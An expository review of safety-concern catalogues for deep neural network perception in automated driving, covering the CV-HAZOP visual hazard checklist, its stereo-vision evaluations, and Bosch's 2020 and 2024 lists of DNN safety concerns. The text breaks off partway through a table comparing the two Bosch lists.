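# Catalogues of safety concerns for deep neural network perception in automated driving

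## Perception networks and the safety vocabulary behind the lists

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into objects, lanes and free space. Developers now use deep neural networks (DNNs) for much of this work. These are many-layered models whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A DNN can miss a pedestrian even when every sensor and line of code works as built, so checking for broken parts will not reveal the reason. Engineers have therefore published catalogues of safety concerns, which list the underlying problems, such as brittleness, poor labels or gaps in the data, through which a perception network can undermine a vehicle's safety. For each entry, a project team can ask whether it applies, what harm could follow and what would reduce the risk.

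The compilers do not all mean the same thing by "concern", and some say little about how they consulted their experts. Much of their vocabulary comes from two international standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and the lists are hard to understand without knowing these terms.

### From images to boxes and labels

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) treats a perception task as a function T: X → Y that gives the correct output for every input. A network is a second function, C: X → Y, that should approximate T. In object detection, X is the set of camera images and Y is the set of possible collections of bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where objects are. In semantic segmentation, the network assigns every pixel a class such as road, person or vehicle. A misperception is any case in which C(x) differs from T(x). Other components may then compare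 the network's output with data from a second sensor, use it to follow an object from frame to frame, or use it to decide whether to brake.

Developers train C on data instead of writing it by hand. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes supervised training, in which developers record a dataset of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ might be a camera image and yᵢ the boxes that an annotator has drawn on it. A loss function L measures how far the network's prediction for an image lies from the annotation. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. If a pedestrian is present and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. An optimisation procedure called gradient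 descent then shifts the network's internal parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole dataset.

Training therefore pushes down an average over the recorded examples, the empirical risk:

R̂(C) = (1/N) Σ L(C(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers care about the expected loss over everything the car will encounter, R(C) = E[L(C(X), Y)]. Nobody can compute it, because that would require the true distribution of images and labels. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that the loss measured on a set of examples is a good substitute, provided that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution the system will face in use. Many of the concerns in the catalogues are ways this condition can fail.

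In safety engineering, "risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The formula above leaves out severity, so a network can have a low empirical risk and still be dangerous. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that standard losses weight every example equally. The data reflect how often each kind of case occurs, but developers have to add severity themselves, by weighting some errors more heavily or by showing the network more of the dangerous cases.

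Engineers limit "everything the car will meet" to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they designed the system for, including weather, region, time of day and road type. A mountain road lies outside the ODD of a system built for highways. People describe an ODD in words ("motorway, daylight, light rain"), but the network receives pixels, so Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of described conditions from the distribution of pixel inputs. A team can collect images for every weather type in its ODD and still miss pixel patterns that matter to the network, because nobody can list those patterns in advance.

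### Why nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

Conventional safety engineering checks a product against a specification, but a pedestrian is hard to specify. The *White Paper* shows this with dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the entry for "person" leads to "human", and each further definition swaps one everyday term for another without giving a criterion that a program could test on an image. Even with a workable definition, the variety of real people would remain a problem. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, mentions the case of a skateboarder whom detection algorithms ignore because the training data contained only people moving at walking speed.

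Not every perception requirement is like this. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) contrasts "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". Engineers can state the obstacle requirement precisely and program it with lidar, radar and signal processing, and the report proposes doing so wherever possible. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the obstacle detector is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting people. It is not enough if the car must hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a person.

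ISO 26262 calls for 83 software methods, and some of them can't be used without a specification. The 2018 report calculated what share of the verification and testing methods remains usable under different conditions, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each kind is lost, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 0.97 of the weighted total remains usable for testing but only 0.26 for verification. A DNN pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor a readable implementation, so presumably even less remains usable than in either of these cases.

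The *White Paper* holds that the training dataset has to count as part of the specification, and must then meet the usual demands of correctness, completeness and consistency. The 2018 report argues that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases, whereas a training set is a finite sample that may not even be representative. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the *White Paper* calls the data only part of the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that only one layer of the specification is missing. Engineers can state the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", and trace it to hazards, and they can write detailed requirements for the data, but they cannot write the layer in between, the rule that takes an image to the right answer.

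### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. The malfunction may be a random hardware failure, such as a light sensor losing sensitivity, or a systematic one, such as a software bug. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they identify hazards, rate them and set safety goals. The rating, from ASIL A up to ASIL D, determines how rigorous the development has to be; hazards that need no special safety measures get the label QM, for quality management.

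The procedure assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended, which is doubtful for perception. ISO 21448 therefore covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense but is not good enough for the situation. ISO (2022) lists among the causes an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor input, and notes that such causes matter particularly for machine learning. These insufficiencies could also be regarded as systematic faults, as the standard acknowledges, but it keeps them separate because they call for different measures.

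*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because companies must spend effort keeping two sets of activities and documents consistent. It also reports finding no way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept with that standard's own methods when the sensors are noisy. It can also be hard to tell which standard covers a problem. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside, where the crack falls under ISO 26262, the moisture under ISO 21448, and the blurred image under both.

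The distinction still matters in practice for a perception DNN. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a module rated only QM under ISO 26262 may fail to identify an object even with all its hardware intact. A team that looked only at that rating would have no reason to examine the module further.

### The chain from cause to hazardous behaviour

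ISO 21448 contains a cause-and-effect model with four links. The first is a functional insufficiency, a weakness present in the system before anything goes wrong. The weakness may be in the specification, which can be incomplete, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short.

A triggering condition, which is a specific circumstance in the driving scenario, then activates the weakness. Several circumstances may have to combine to do this. Foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a highway function in a city, also counts as a triggering condition.

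The activated weakness then produces an output insufficiency, which is a wrong or missing output from the component, such as a missed detection of a pedestrian. This is still an event inside the system.

The last link is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. This may result from one component's bad output, or it may require bad outputs from several. If the camera network misses a pedestrian but radar reports them, the car may still brake. Hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if somebody is in the way and nobody can regain control in time. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The mistake is dangerous mainly if another car is following closely.

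Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, put the safety concern in front of all this, as the source of the functional insufficiency (other lists, and Bosch's own earlier one, word the definition differently). Their worked example is a road sign. Suppose a car comes to a sign that requires it to stop, of a kind absent from the training data:

| Link | In the example |
|---|---|
| Safety concern | Developers did not train the network on similar signs |
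| Functional insufficiency | The network does not generalise to signs of this kind |
| Triggering condition | Such a sign stands at the roadside |
| Output insufficiency | The network does not recognise the sign |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not stop |

If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, its output is still wrong, but the car stops. The chain breaks between the network and the vehicle, so no hazard follows.

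The driver of that car would notice nothing, and the car would pass a test that checked only whether it stopped. But the gap in the training data would remain, and the network may classify the next unfamiliar sign as a speed limit. Abrecht and colleagues therefore describe a concern as making wrong outputs, and the hazardous behaviour that results from them, more likely but not certain.

Counting wrong outputs is therefore a poor measure of danger. Salay and colleagues separate hazardous misperceptions from benign ones by describing patterns. One pattern might consist of all frames in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres of the car. A stricter one might consist of all drives in which this happens in at least 30% of the frames. Missing a distant vehicle may make no difference, but when a car is waiting to turn left across traffic, missing the oncoming vehicle for a short run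 of frames can be enough to cause a crash. Which patterns matter depends on the manoeuvre, and engineers have to work that out by analysis and experiment.

### Why engineers list causes

Abrecht and colleagues list concerns rather than wrong outputs (such as a missed pedestrian, a missed sign or a phantom vehicle) because the same wrong output can come from different concerns, under very different triggering conditions. It then needs different mitigations, or measures to reduce the risk. For example, a network may miss an ordinary stop sign, of a kind it has seen thousands of times, because somebody has stuck on an adversarial patch, a pattern made to mislead the network. The concern here is brittleness, so more pictures of unusual signs would do little. Training on manipulated images or checking the camera against another sensor might help.

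Experiments in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) show that a single entry called "missed pedestrian" would obscure important differences between failures. In the baseline runs, the system detected both adults and children unreliably. Varying one factor at a time was more informative. When body size was isolated, the system systematically failed to detect children. When clothing varied, it detected adults well overall but braked late for at least one in bright clothes. In 50% fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, it consistently missed the children and sometimes detected the adults late.

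Five runs are few. In ISO 21448 terms, these experiments varied triggering conditions, but they did not establish why the network is weak on children. The training data may include too few children, or small objects may be harder to detect at any given distance. The first explanation calls for more data, the second perhaps for a better camera or a different network. Deciding between them requires tracing the network's output to a cause, which can be difficult for a DNN.

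A second advantage of listing causes is that the same list can apply to different systems. Incorrect labels, for example, are a concern for any network trained on labelled images, whatever the car. Mitigations are harder to transfer because their effectiveness depends on the system and task. They also do not match concerns one to one. Combining several sensors can help against both adversarial patches and detections that flicker from frame to frame, while brittleness has several possible remedies.

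### The assurance case

All this work is meant to support an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers start with a claim about the whole vehicle and break it down into narrower claims until a test result, an analysis or a review can support each one. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, due to take effect in January 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The proposal before the forum required manufacturers to document such a case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For perception, the hard part is connecting claims about a component to the claim about the vehicle. Salay and colleagues quote two sample claims from an earlier template: that the vehicles average at most 89 crashes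 per million miles, and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the second figure affects the first. Safety concerns add another difficulty because they are reasons to doubt the evidence. If the test images are mislabelled, for example, the 87% may be wrong. Willers and colleagues therefore want the argument to show that developers have identified, understood and mitigated every concern related to the system's safety, which they can hardly do without a list of concerns.

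## CV-HAZOP: nine experts and more than 900 visual hazards

In 2015, four researchers at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna published a checklist of more than 900 circumstances that can make a computer vision program fail. Its entries range from errors in training labels to a mirror that makes one lamp look like two. They called it CV-HAZOP, after the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a safety analysis method from the chemical industry.

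Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues compiled the list because they were dissatisfied with test data. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), they observe that algorithms with high benchmark scores often do badly in the real world, and that hardly anyone evaluates the benchmarks themselves. Nobody can test every possible image, since even a greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 forms. Testers have to pick a representative example of each kind of difficulty, so they need to know what kinds there are. In a short magazine article, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger describe the aim as choosing the right 100 kilometres of driving instead of recording a million.

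The entries are "visual hazards", which are elements of a scene, or relations between elements, known to be difficult for vision algorithms, much as optical illusions are for people. ISO 26262 uses "hazard" differently. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, explains that the word here mostly refers to a loss of sensor data quality, which reduces the safety of the intended functionality. In ISO 21448 terms, most entries are triggering conditions, such as fog or glare. Bosch's safety concerns arise earlier, in how developers built and trained the network.

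### Locations, parameters and guide words

In a HAZOP, experts divide a system into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words. For a pipe in a chemical plant, "no flow" might suggest a blockage, and "reverse flow" might suggest a failed valve. The experts then work out the consequences of each deviation.

Zendel and colleagues considered two other standard methods. Failure modes and effects analysis examines how each component can fail, and fault tree analysis works back from an accident to its causes. They preferred HAZOP because analysts can use it when they know little about the system at the outset, and because its guide words prompt ideas that the other methods would not.

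The system had to cover any vision algorithm, together with the world in front of the camera. The model therefore follows the flow of information, starting with light that leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and bounces off objects, perhaps several times. The light then reaches the camera, called the observer, which turns it into digital data from which the algorithm extracts information. Information can be lost at each step, and the analysts filed each hazard under the place where the loss first occurs. For example, a lamp that flickers at 50 hertz counts as a hazard of the light source even if the only visible symptom is a wrong output from the algorithm.

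This gives five parts, which the analysis expands into seven "locations". It splits the observer into optomechanics (such as the lens and aperture) and electronics, and adds a location called "objects" for what happens between several objects, such as one hiding another.

Each location has its own parameters, 52 in all. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles. Choosing the parameters takes judgement, because too few leave gaps in the analysis and too many make it laborious and repetitive.

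CV-HAZOP uses 17 guide words. Seven are common to every HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". CV-HAZOP adds five for space, including "close/remote" and "in front of/behind", and five for time, including "faster/slower". Combining each of 52 parameters with each guide word gives 884 prompts.

### Working through some entries

Four rows from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, slightly reworded, show what the experts made of these prompts:

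| No. | Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 | Medium, transparency | Less | The medium is optically thicker than expected | Less light passes through | Low contrast leads to mismatches |
| 299 | Object, position | Remote | The object is further away than expected | It covers only a few pixels | It merges into the background and goes undetected |
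| 6 | Light sources, number | As well as | Mirrors create false light sources | Lights appear where there are none | The algorithm confuses the positions of the lights |
| 1365 | Algorithm, models | Other than | The training labels contain errors | The resulting model is inaccurate | Results are wrong or ambiguous |

Row 183 applies the guide word "less" to the transparency of the medium. On a road, air that is less transparent than expected is fog or haze. Less light from distant objects reaches the camera, contrast falls, and the algorithm makes incorrect matches. A tester can use the row to specify test images that show the same street with increasing amounts of fog.

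Row 299 applies to pedestrian detection, where a person far down the road may occupy so few pixels that the detector treats them as background. The same combination, "remote" with the position of an object, also produced an entry in which the object looks smaller than expected and the algorithm fails to recognise it correctly. One combination can therefore yield several entries, which is how 884 combinations could produce 947 entries that the experts considered unique and meaningful.

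Each row of the checklist ends with the risk. A HAZOP normally also looks for counteractions, but the checklist has no column for them or for a hazard's likelihood or severity, so it doesn't rank a missed pedestrian above a slightly wrong colour.

### How the experts divided and merged the work

The figures of nine experts and one year come from the magazine article. The 2015 paper does not say how many experts took part. It has four authors and thanks six other people for extensive contributions, three from Siemens in Munich and one each from Heidelberg University, the research institute Fraunhofer IPA and AIT itself. That makes ten people rather than nine, and neither text explains the difference. The contributors had expertise in testing, safety analysis and computer vision.

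They worked in parallel and overlapped deliberately, with at least three of the four authors covering each of the seven locations. Each contributor assigned at least one meaning to a combination, traced the direct consequences, and derived hazards from them. They then compared and discussed their results and merged them into one list.

The experts discarded a combination as "meaningless" only if none of them found a meaningful interpretation. "Close" and "remote", for example, make no sense for a camera's electronics. A single expert could thus put an entry on the list, and there is no mention of a way for the others to remove it. The rule suits a search for hazards, where leaving one out is worse than including one too many, but an entry's presence doesn't show that the experts agreed about it.

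Zendel states that the discussions also helped remove duplicates and improve consistency. He does not say when two entries counted as the same or how many were removed. The published accounts also omit which combinations the outside contributors handled and how many meetings were held. They include no measure of agreement such as Delphi panels, which question experts in repeated rounds, can provide.

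How the group settled differing readings of a guide word is not documented either. Every guide word had a short definition and an example, but the experts were free to go beyond them. Judging by the checklist, they seem to have often kept both readings, which does no harm when both are sensible. For example, "No" applied to the position of a light source appears once as an unknown position, so that the algorithm cannot relate a shadow to its light source, and once as a source infinitely far away, whose rays are parallel.

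Other cases look more like unresolved inconsistencies. In the entries on sampling by the camera's electronics, the guide word "more" in one row means more brightness levels, which is finer sampling. A few rows later it means a lower frame rate, which is coarser sampling, so an engineer checking whether the list covers low frame rates has to look under "more".

### Testing the list on stereo vision

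A checklist of difficulties is useful only if its entries are difficult. Zendel and colleagues tested whether theirs were, using stereo vision, in which a program compares the images from two side-by-side cameras. Closer objects shift more between the two images, and the program calculates distance from this shift, called the disparity.

Six vision experts, some of them new to the list, went through all 947 entries. They judged 552 not applicable to stereo vision and could not decide on 106 from the existing images alone, which left 289. They then searched three public datasets for these hazards and outlined the affected areas. They found 34 different hazards in the 26 indoor image pairs of Middlebury 2006, 57 in the 23 pairs of Middlebury 2014 and 76 in the 194 street scenes of KITTI. Even KITTI therefore covered only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Most of those found involved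 overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or objects hiding one another. Many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources together were missing from all three datasets.

The researchers then ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels or the algorithm gave no value. The table shows the error rate inside the outlined areas divided by the error rate over whole images. Its figures come from a 2017 journal version, which Zendel reprints and which differs slightly from the 2015 paper.

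| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 |

If an algorithm gets 20% of all pixels wrong, a ratio of 1.5 means it gets 30% wrong in the hazardous areas. All 18 ratios are above 1.

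Small patches might give different results from whole images for reasons unrelated to hazards. As a control, the researchers placed 100 patches of the same size at random positions for each outlined area. They compared errors using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired results and does not assume a particular distribution. Significance at the 5% level requires a z value of 1.96. Errors in the random patches did not differ significantly from those in whole images (z = 1.10), but errors in the outlined areas did (z = 9.64). When each algorithm was tested separately, the difference between outlined areas and whole images was significant for five of the six, but not for SCAA (z = 0.87).

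KITTI is the dataset closest to driving, but its results are the least reliable. Its reference distances came from a laser scanner, which has trouble with some of the same things as the cameras, such as reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. Reference distances were available for 45.7% of the pixels overall but only 37.0% of those in the outlined areas.

The experiment shows that experts using the checklist can find areas that are hard for stereo algorithms. No group of experts marked difficult areas without it, so the experiment does not show how much the checklist helped. Even without its 947 entries, a vision researcher would suspect that a blank white wall will cause trouble. The datasets contained only a minority of the relevant hazards, so most of the list remained untested.

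### The 2017 revision

Analysts using the list had to interpret each generic entry themselves. A second paper from 2017, also reprinted by Zendel, reports that they might read the same entry in considerably different ways. Because the original procedure was lenient, it passed this disagreement on to the list's users.

The team therefore wrote a separate list for each task. They decided whether each entry mattered for the task, then agreed on a single wording that described as precisely as possible what a test image must show. Row 183 became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance from the observer. Row 6 became a light source and its mirror image on the same line of the picture, such as a candle on a table in front of a large mirror. This can mislead stereo algorithms, because they look for matching points along that line. The team revised the wordings again after the analysts first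 used them, to clear up misunderstandings and remove further duplicates.

For stereo vision, the team set aside most hazards that involve time and began with about 750 entries. It quickly dismissed many as irrelevant and discussed the remaining 350. Some of these were too extreme for indoor scenes and road traffic, and many turned out to be duplicates once they were worded concretely. The final list had 117 entries.

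The authors and two additional analysts then applied the list to five groups of datasets, with at least two people examining each dataset. They found 48 of the 117 hazards and no examples of 50 others. Some of the missing hazards could easily occur on a car, such as a crack across the lens, dried mud on one of two cameras, or one sensor slightly out of focus. The team also dropped entries from the evaluation when the correct distances were missing or the affected area was too small. When the experts disagreed about an entry, they dropped it instead of settling the dispute. This is the clearest statement about disagreement in the list's history.

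The images with hazards were also harder than the rest for a different set of algorithms, which included a trained neural network, MC-CNN. On the film dataset Sintel, 13 hazard images separated good algorithms from bad ones about as well as a random selection of the same size. Unlike the random images, the hazard images come with descriptions of what makes them difficult, which can help explain an algorithm's failure.

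### From 947 entries to 1,470

While the stereo list shrank, the general list seemed to grow. A 2018 paper reports more than 1,000 entries in it, and Zendel's 2023 dissertation gives 1,470 for the online version.

Part of this growth may come from how entries were counted. The 2017 journal article still gives the total as 947, but one of its sample entries is numbered 1350. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has 1,470 numbered rows, but some contain only the word "MISSING", and others only refer the reader elsewhere ("See No"). Zendel does not explain how the two totals relate. The checklist has fewer than 1,470 distinct hazards, and it is unclear how many were added after 2015.

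In practice, the exact total matters less than how users filter the list. Filtering for stereo vision left 289 entries in the first attempt and 117 in the second. In an annotated copy of the checklist, another user marked rows that are not safety-related image transformations in one colour and rows that do not suit the user's approach in another.

### Adapting the list to neural networks

The 2018 paper introduced WildDash, a set of test images for semantic segmentation networks. It applied the checklist to the kind of perception system that automated vehicles use. The motivation was that a network's mistakes are hard to trace to a cause. If the hazards in every test image are recorded, testers can at least see which visual conditions coincide with failures.

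The team again reworded the relevant entries for the task, but this time also merged them into ten groups: blur, road coverage, lens distortion, the car's own bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, particles, underexposure, unusual variants of an object, and dirt, raindrops or reflections on the windscreen. It did so because real footage does not contain enough examples of each individual hazard, and because it is often unclear from an image which hazard caused an effect. Blur, for instance, may come from motion or poor focus, which are separate entries in the checklist but look alike in a photograph.

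The researchers selected about 1,800 frames from dashcam videos recorded around the world, then narrowed them to 70 for public use and 141 for a hidden benchmark. They rated each hazard group in each frame as absent, low or high, so that testers can compare a network's performance at the three levels. They also added 15 images that a network should mark as invalid rather than interpret as road scenes, including an aquarium, an upside-down street and a close-up of a white wall.

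The comparison may not isolate the effect of a single hazard, because frames with raindrops on the windscreen, for example, are probably also darker than average. WildDash can also reveal a failure in fog without showing whether the training data or the network itself caused it, a limit it shares with the experiments on child pedestrians.

### Where the grid stops

Because the search follows a grid of locations, parameters and guide words, readers can trace each entry to the combination that produced it and check for a missing hazard by looking up the combination where it should appear. A list from an open discussion cannot be checked this way. However, the grid is exhaustive only with respect to its underlying model, which describes the path of light to a finished algorithm.

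CV-HAZOP has no separate location for training, which appears in a few rows under the "models" of the algorithm. Besides the label errors in row 1365, these rows include a trained model that covers too few variants of its task (row 1353) and training that stopped too early, so that the model learned only some of the relevant situations (row 1378). Row 1380 concerns a system that keeps learning in operation and eventually treats a critical situation as normal because it has occurred so often. Each of these serious problems gets a row or two, about as much space as a flickering lamp, though some reappear in the later catalogues as separate concerns.

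The method does not require this imbalance. Analysts could treat the training data as a location, with parameters such as label accuracy and variety of weather, and apply the same guide words to them. Applying "less" to "variety of weather" would lead them to a gap in the data. The extension that Zendel announced in 2023 instead applies the analysis to lidar sensors.

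## Bosch's list: how concerns were defined, bounded and revised, 2020 to 2024

CV-HAZOP has only a few rows on training a network. In January 2020, four engineers at the supplier Bosch published a list of nine "safety concerns" that deals mainly with how developers train and test networks. Two of them, Stephanie Abrecht and Shervin Raafatnia, later revised the list with two other Bosch colleagues. They posted a version with fourteen concerns in September 2023 and, in July 2024, the text that *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* had accepted.

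Willers and colleagues wrote the 2020 list because they found that most papers on safety in deep learning discussed it only at a high level. They recommended CV-HAZOP as a remedy because testers can take difficult cases from it. A tester might use CV-HAZOP to choose images of fog, and Bosch's list to ask whether results on those images reliably predict how the network will behave in real fog.

### Two definitions

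In 2020, Willers and colleagues defined a safety concern as an underlying issue that may negatively affect the safety of a system. They added that it is either the direct root of a functional insufficiency or a black-box trait that makes safety hard to assess. Training data without wheelchair users would be a root, because the network may never learn to detect them. The features a network extracts from an image are a black-box trait, because an engineer who cannot tell why the network detects a pedestrian will find it hard to predict when it will miss one.

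Abrecht and colleagues define a concern more briefly, as a source of a functional insufficiency in the DNN. They drop the part about black-box traits without comment, although the shorter definition changes what belongs on the list. They stress that it fits with ISO 21448, because it places concerns directly before that standard's chain from functional insufficiency to hazardous behaviour.

One way to test an entry is to imagine repeating the whole development with that concern removed and everything else unchanged. If training now produces a network with different weaknesses, the concern was a source of them. Gaps in the training data pass easily. Three other entries do not:

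- **Leakage.** Near-identical images in the training and test sets inflate the test score. If developers replace the duplicates in the test set, the score falls but the network stays the same.
- **Weak metrics.** A metric that averages over all objects can hide a dangerous pattern of errors. A better metric would reveal the pattern without changing the errors.
- **Incomprehensibility.** A tool that explained the network's decisions would help engineers find its weaknesses, but the weaknesses would be there with or without the tool.

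The descriptions in the 2024 article support this reading. Abrecht and colleagues write that incomprehensibility limits the safety argument and leaves engineers with mostly statistical tests, that leakage makes evaluation unreliable, and that average metrics can leave insufficiencies undetected. Each of these concerns makes an existing insufficiency harder to find.

A weak metric can also make a network seem less safe than it is. In an example from Willers and colleagues, a car with automatic emergency braking drives at 30 kilometres per hour and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss hardly matters because the car would need a minute to get there, but a standard metric gives it the same weight as a miss directly in front of the car. The low safety rating that results is a problem for the developers, but it does not cause any insufficiency.

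One defence of the later definition is that developers use metrics to choose between networks. Suppose a test set contains 900 distant pedestrians and 100 near ones. Network A misses 50, all of them distant, and network B misses 40, all of them near. B has the higher average detection rate, 96% against 95%, so a team that relies on this metric will put the more dangerous network in the car. The metric has then contributed to the danger on the road, although it did not cause B's weakness.

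The other defence relies on the term "functional insufficiency", which for ISO includes insufficiencies of specification as well as of performance. If a carmaker requires the detector to reach a certain average score, the weak metric is part of the specification and could itself count as an insufficiency. This argument works for some metrics, but not for incomprehensibility or leakage. It is also hard to reconcile with Bosch's definition, which places the insufficiency in the network.

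*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) supports the stricter reading. In that model, insufficiencies in the trained network cause wrong outputs, and limitations in the training data or the network's architecture may cause those insufficiencies. The model does not include evaluation among the causes.

Brittleness means that small changes to the input can cause large changes in the output, which sounds like a functional insufficiency rather than the source of one. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) classifies it that way, listing lack of robustness as one of five insufficiencies. Abrecht and colleagues object that these five are missing properties, whereas their own list gives underlying sources. That distinction is clear for some entries on their list, such as poor labels, but much less so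 for brittleness.

A team that applied the 2024 definition literally would have to delete several entries, including some of its best reasons to distrust its own test results. The authors kept those entries, so the broad opening sentence of the 2020 definition describes the 2024 list better than the 2024 definition does. Even the 2020 clause about black-box traits does not quite cover metrics and leakage, which are features of the testing rather than the system.

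Other engineers have continued to use the broad wording. Schwalbe (2023), at the supplier Continental, used it in slides from May 2023, four months before the revision appeared. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) follow the 2020 paper in defining concerns as AI-specific underlying issues that may negatively affect a system's safety. They do not cite the revision, so they may never have compared the two definitions.

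### What the list covers

Abrecht and colleagues state their scope in more detail than the 2020 paper did. Their list covers networks trained by supervised learning, including semi-supervised and self-supervised variants, which need fewer human labels. It excludes recurrent networks, which carry memory from one input to the next, although the 2020 paper's definition of a DNN allowed them.

The task must also have no feedback loop. A network that steered the car directly would have one, because its output would change what the camera records next.

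To be in scope, a network must produce dense outputs, such as a class for every pixel, boxes around all objects, or optical flow (the apparent motion of each point between two images). Networks that give a single label to a whole image are excluded. Dense outputs have too many possible values to analyse exhaustively. With 20 classes and a million pixels, a segmentation network has 20^1,000,000 possible outputs for one image.

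Finally, the authors assume a fixed system and a fixed intended use. This means that nobody adds a new type of sensor or changes how the car combines its sensors, and that users keep to the conditions the system was designed for. A team that adds lidar halfway through a project would therefore have to go through the list again. The assumption about use also excludes foreseeable misuse, which ISO 21448 counts as a triggering condition.

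The car's sensors age, which changes the images they produce. This change counts as a distributional shift over time, one of the fourteen concerns.

### Rules for what goes on the list

The most important rule in the 2024 article is that entries describe problems, not remedies. The 2020 paper listed nine concerns and ten mitigation approaches, and matched them in a table that gave five approaches for brittleness and one for labelling quality. Abrecht and colleagues left the mitigations out of the 2024 article, partly because these depend on the particular system.

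They use the rule to criticise *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), in which Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. A lack of robustness is a problem, but monitoring is a measure that can help with several problems at once. Bosch's list therefore doesn't include monitoring for unfamiliar inputs.

The line is not always so clear, because some of the 2020 entries are little more than a missing remedy. For example, "Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics" has a single mitigation, "evaluating performance with respect to safety". That advice is uncontroversial, but it leaves the team to work out what a safe metric would be.

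Another rule is that an entry must be specific to the application, here perception for automated driving, but usable in more than one project. "Insufficient labelling quality" qualifies. A complaint about the labels in one company's dataset would be too narrow, and the alignment of AI with human intentions in general would be too broad, so the list covers alignment only within the ODD. The paper presents the list as a contribution to the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which applies to AI of any kind. One of the framework's four functions, "map", is to identify the risks in a given context, and the list is meant to help with that step for driving.

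The journal version also allows concerns to overlap, and keeps them separate where merging them would hide a difference. Its example is distributional shift, a mismatch between the development data and the data the network receives on the road. The mismatch may develop after release, as new vehicle models appear or sensors age, or it may exist from the start, because developers trained the network on images from a different camera or on synthetic images. In both cases the network receives unfamiliar inputs, but a team can look for an initial mismatch before release, whereas later changes call for measures throughout the product's life. The list therefore has separate entries for "distributional shift over time" and "domain mismatch".

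The same reasoning could have produced more entries. For example, brittleness includes detections that flicker from one video frame to the next. A system can often bridge these brief gaps by tracking the object, but tracking does not help against an adversarial patch that hides a sign for as long as the car can see it.

The list has no entry for slow predictions either. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* treats lack of efficiency as a separate insufficiency. Abrecht and colleagues mention this proposal and agree that a late prediction can do the same damage as a false one, but they treat delay as one more property to evaluate under the concern about metrics. This is the closest the article comes to recording a rejected candidate. The decision is debatable, because a better metric would only measure the delay, and reducing it requires faster hardware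 or a smaller model.

### From nine concerns to fourteen

The table follows the authors' mapping from old concerns to revised ones and adds the category in which each revised concern appears.

| Change | 2020 concern | 2024 concern | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Open-world context |
| Kept | Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | DNN characteristics |
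| Kept | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Analysis and evaluation |
| Kept | Brittleness of DNNs | Brittleness | DNN characteristics |
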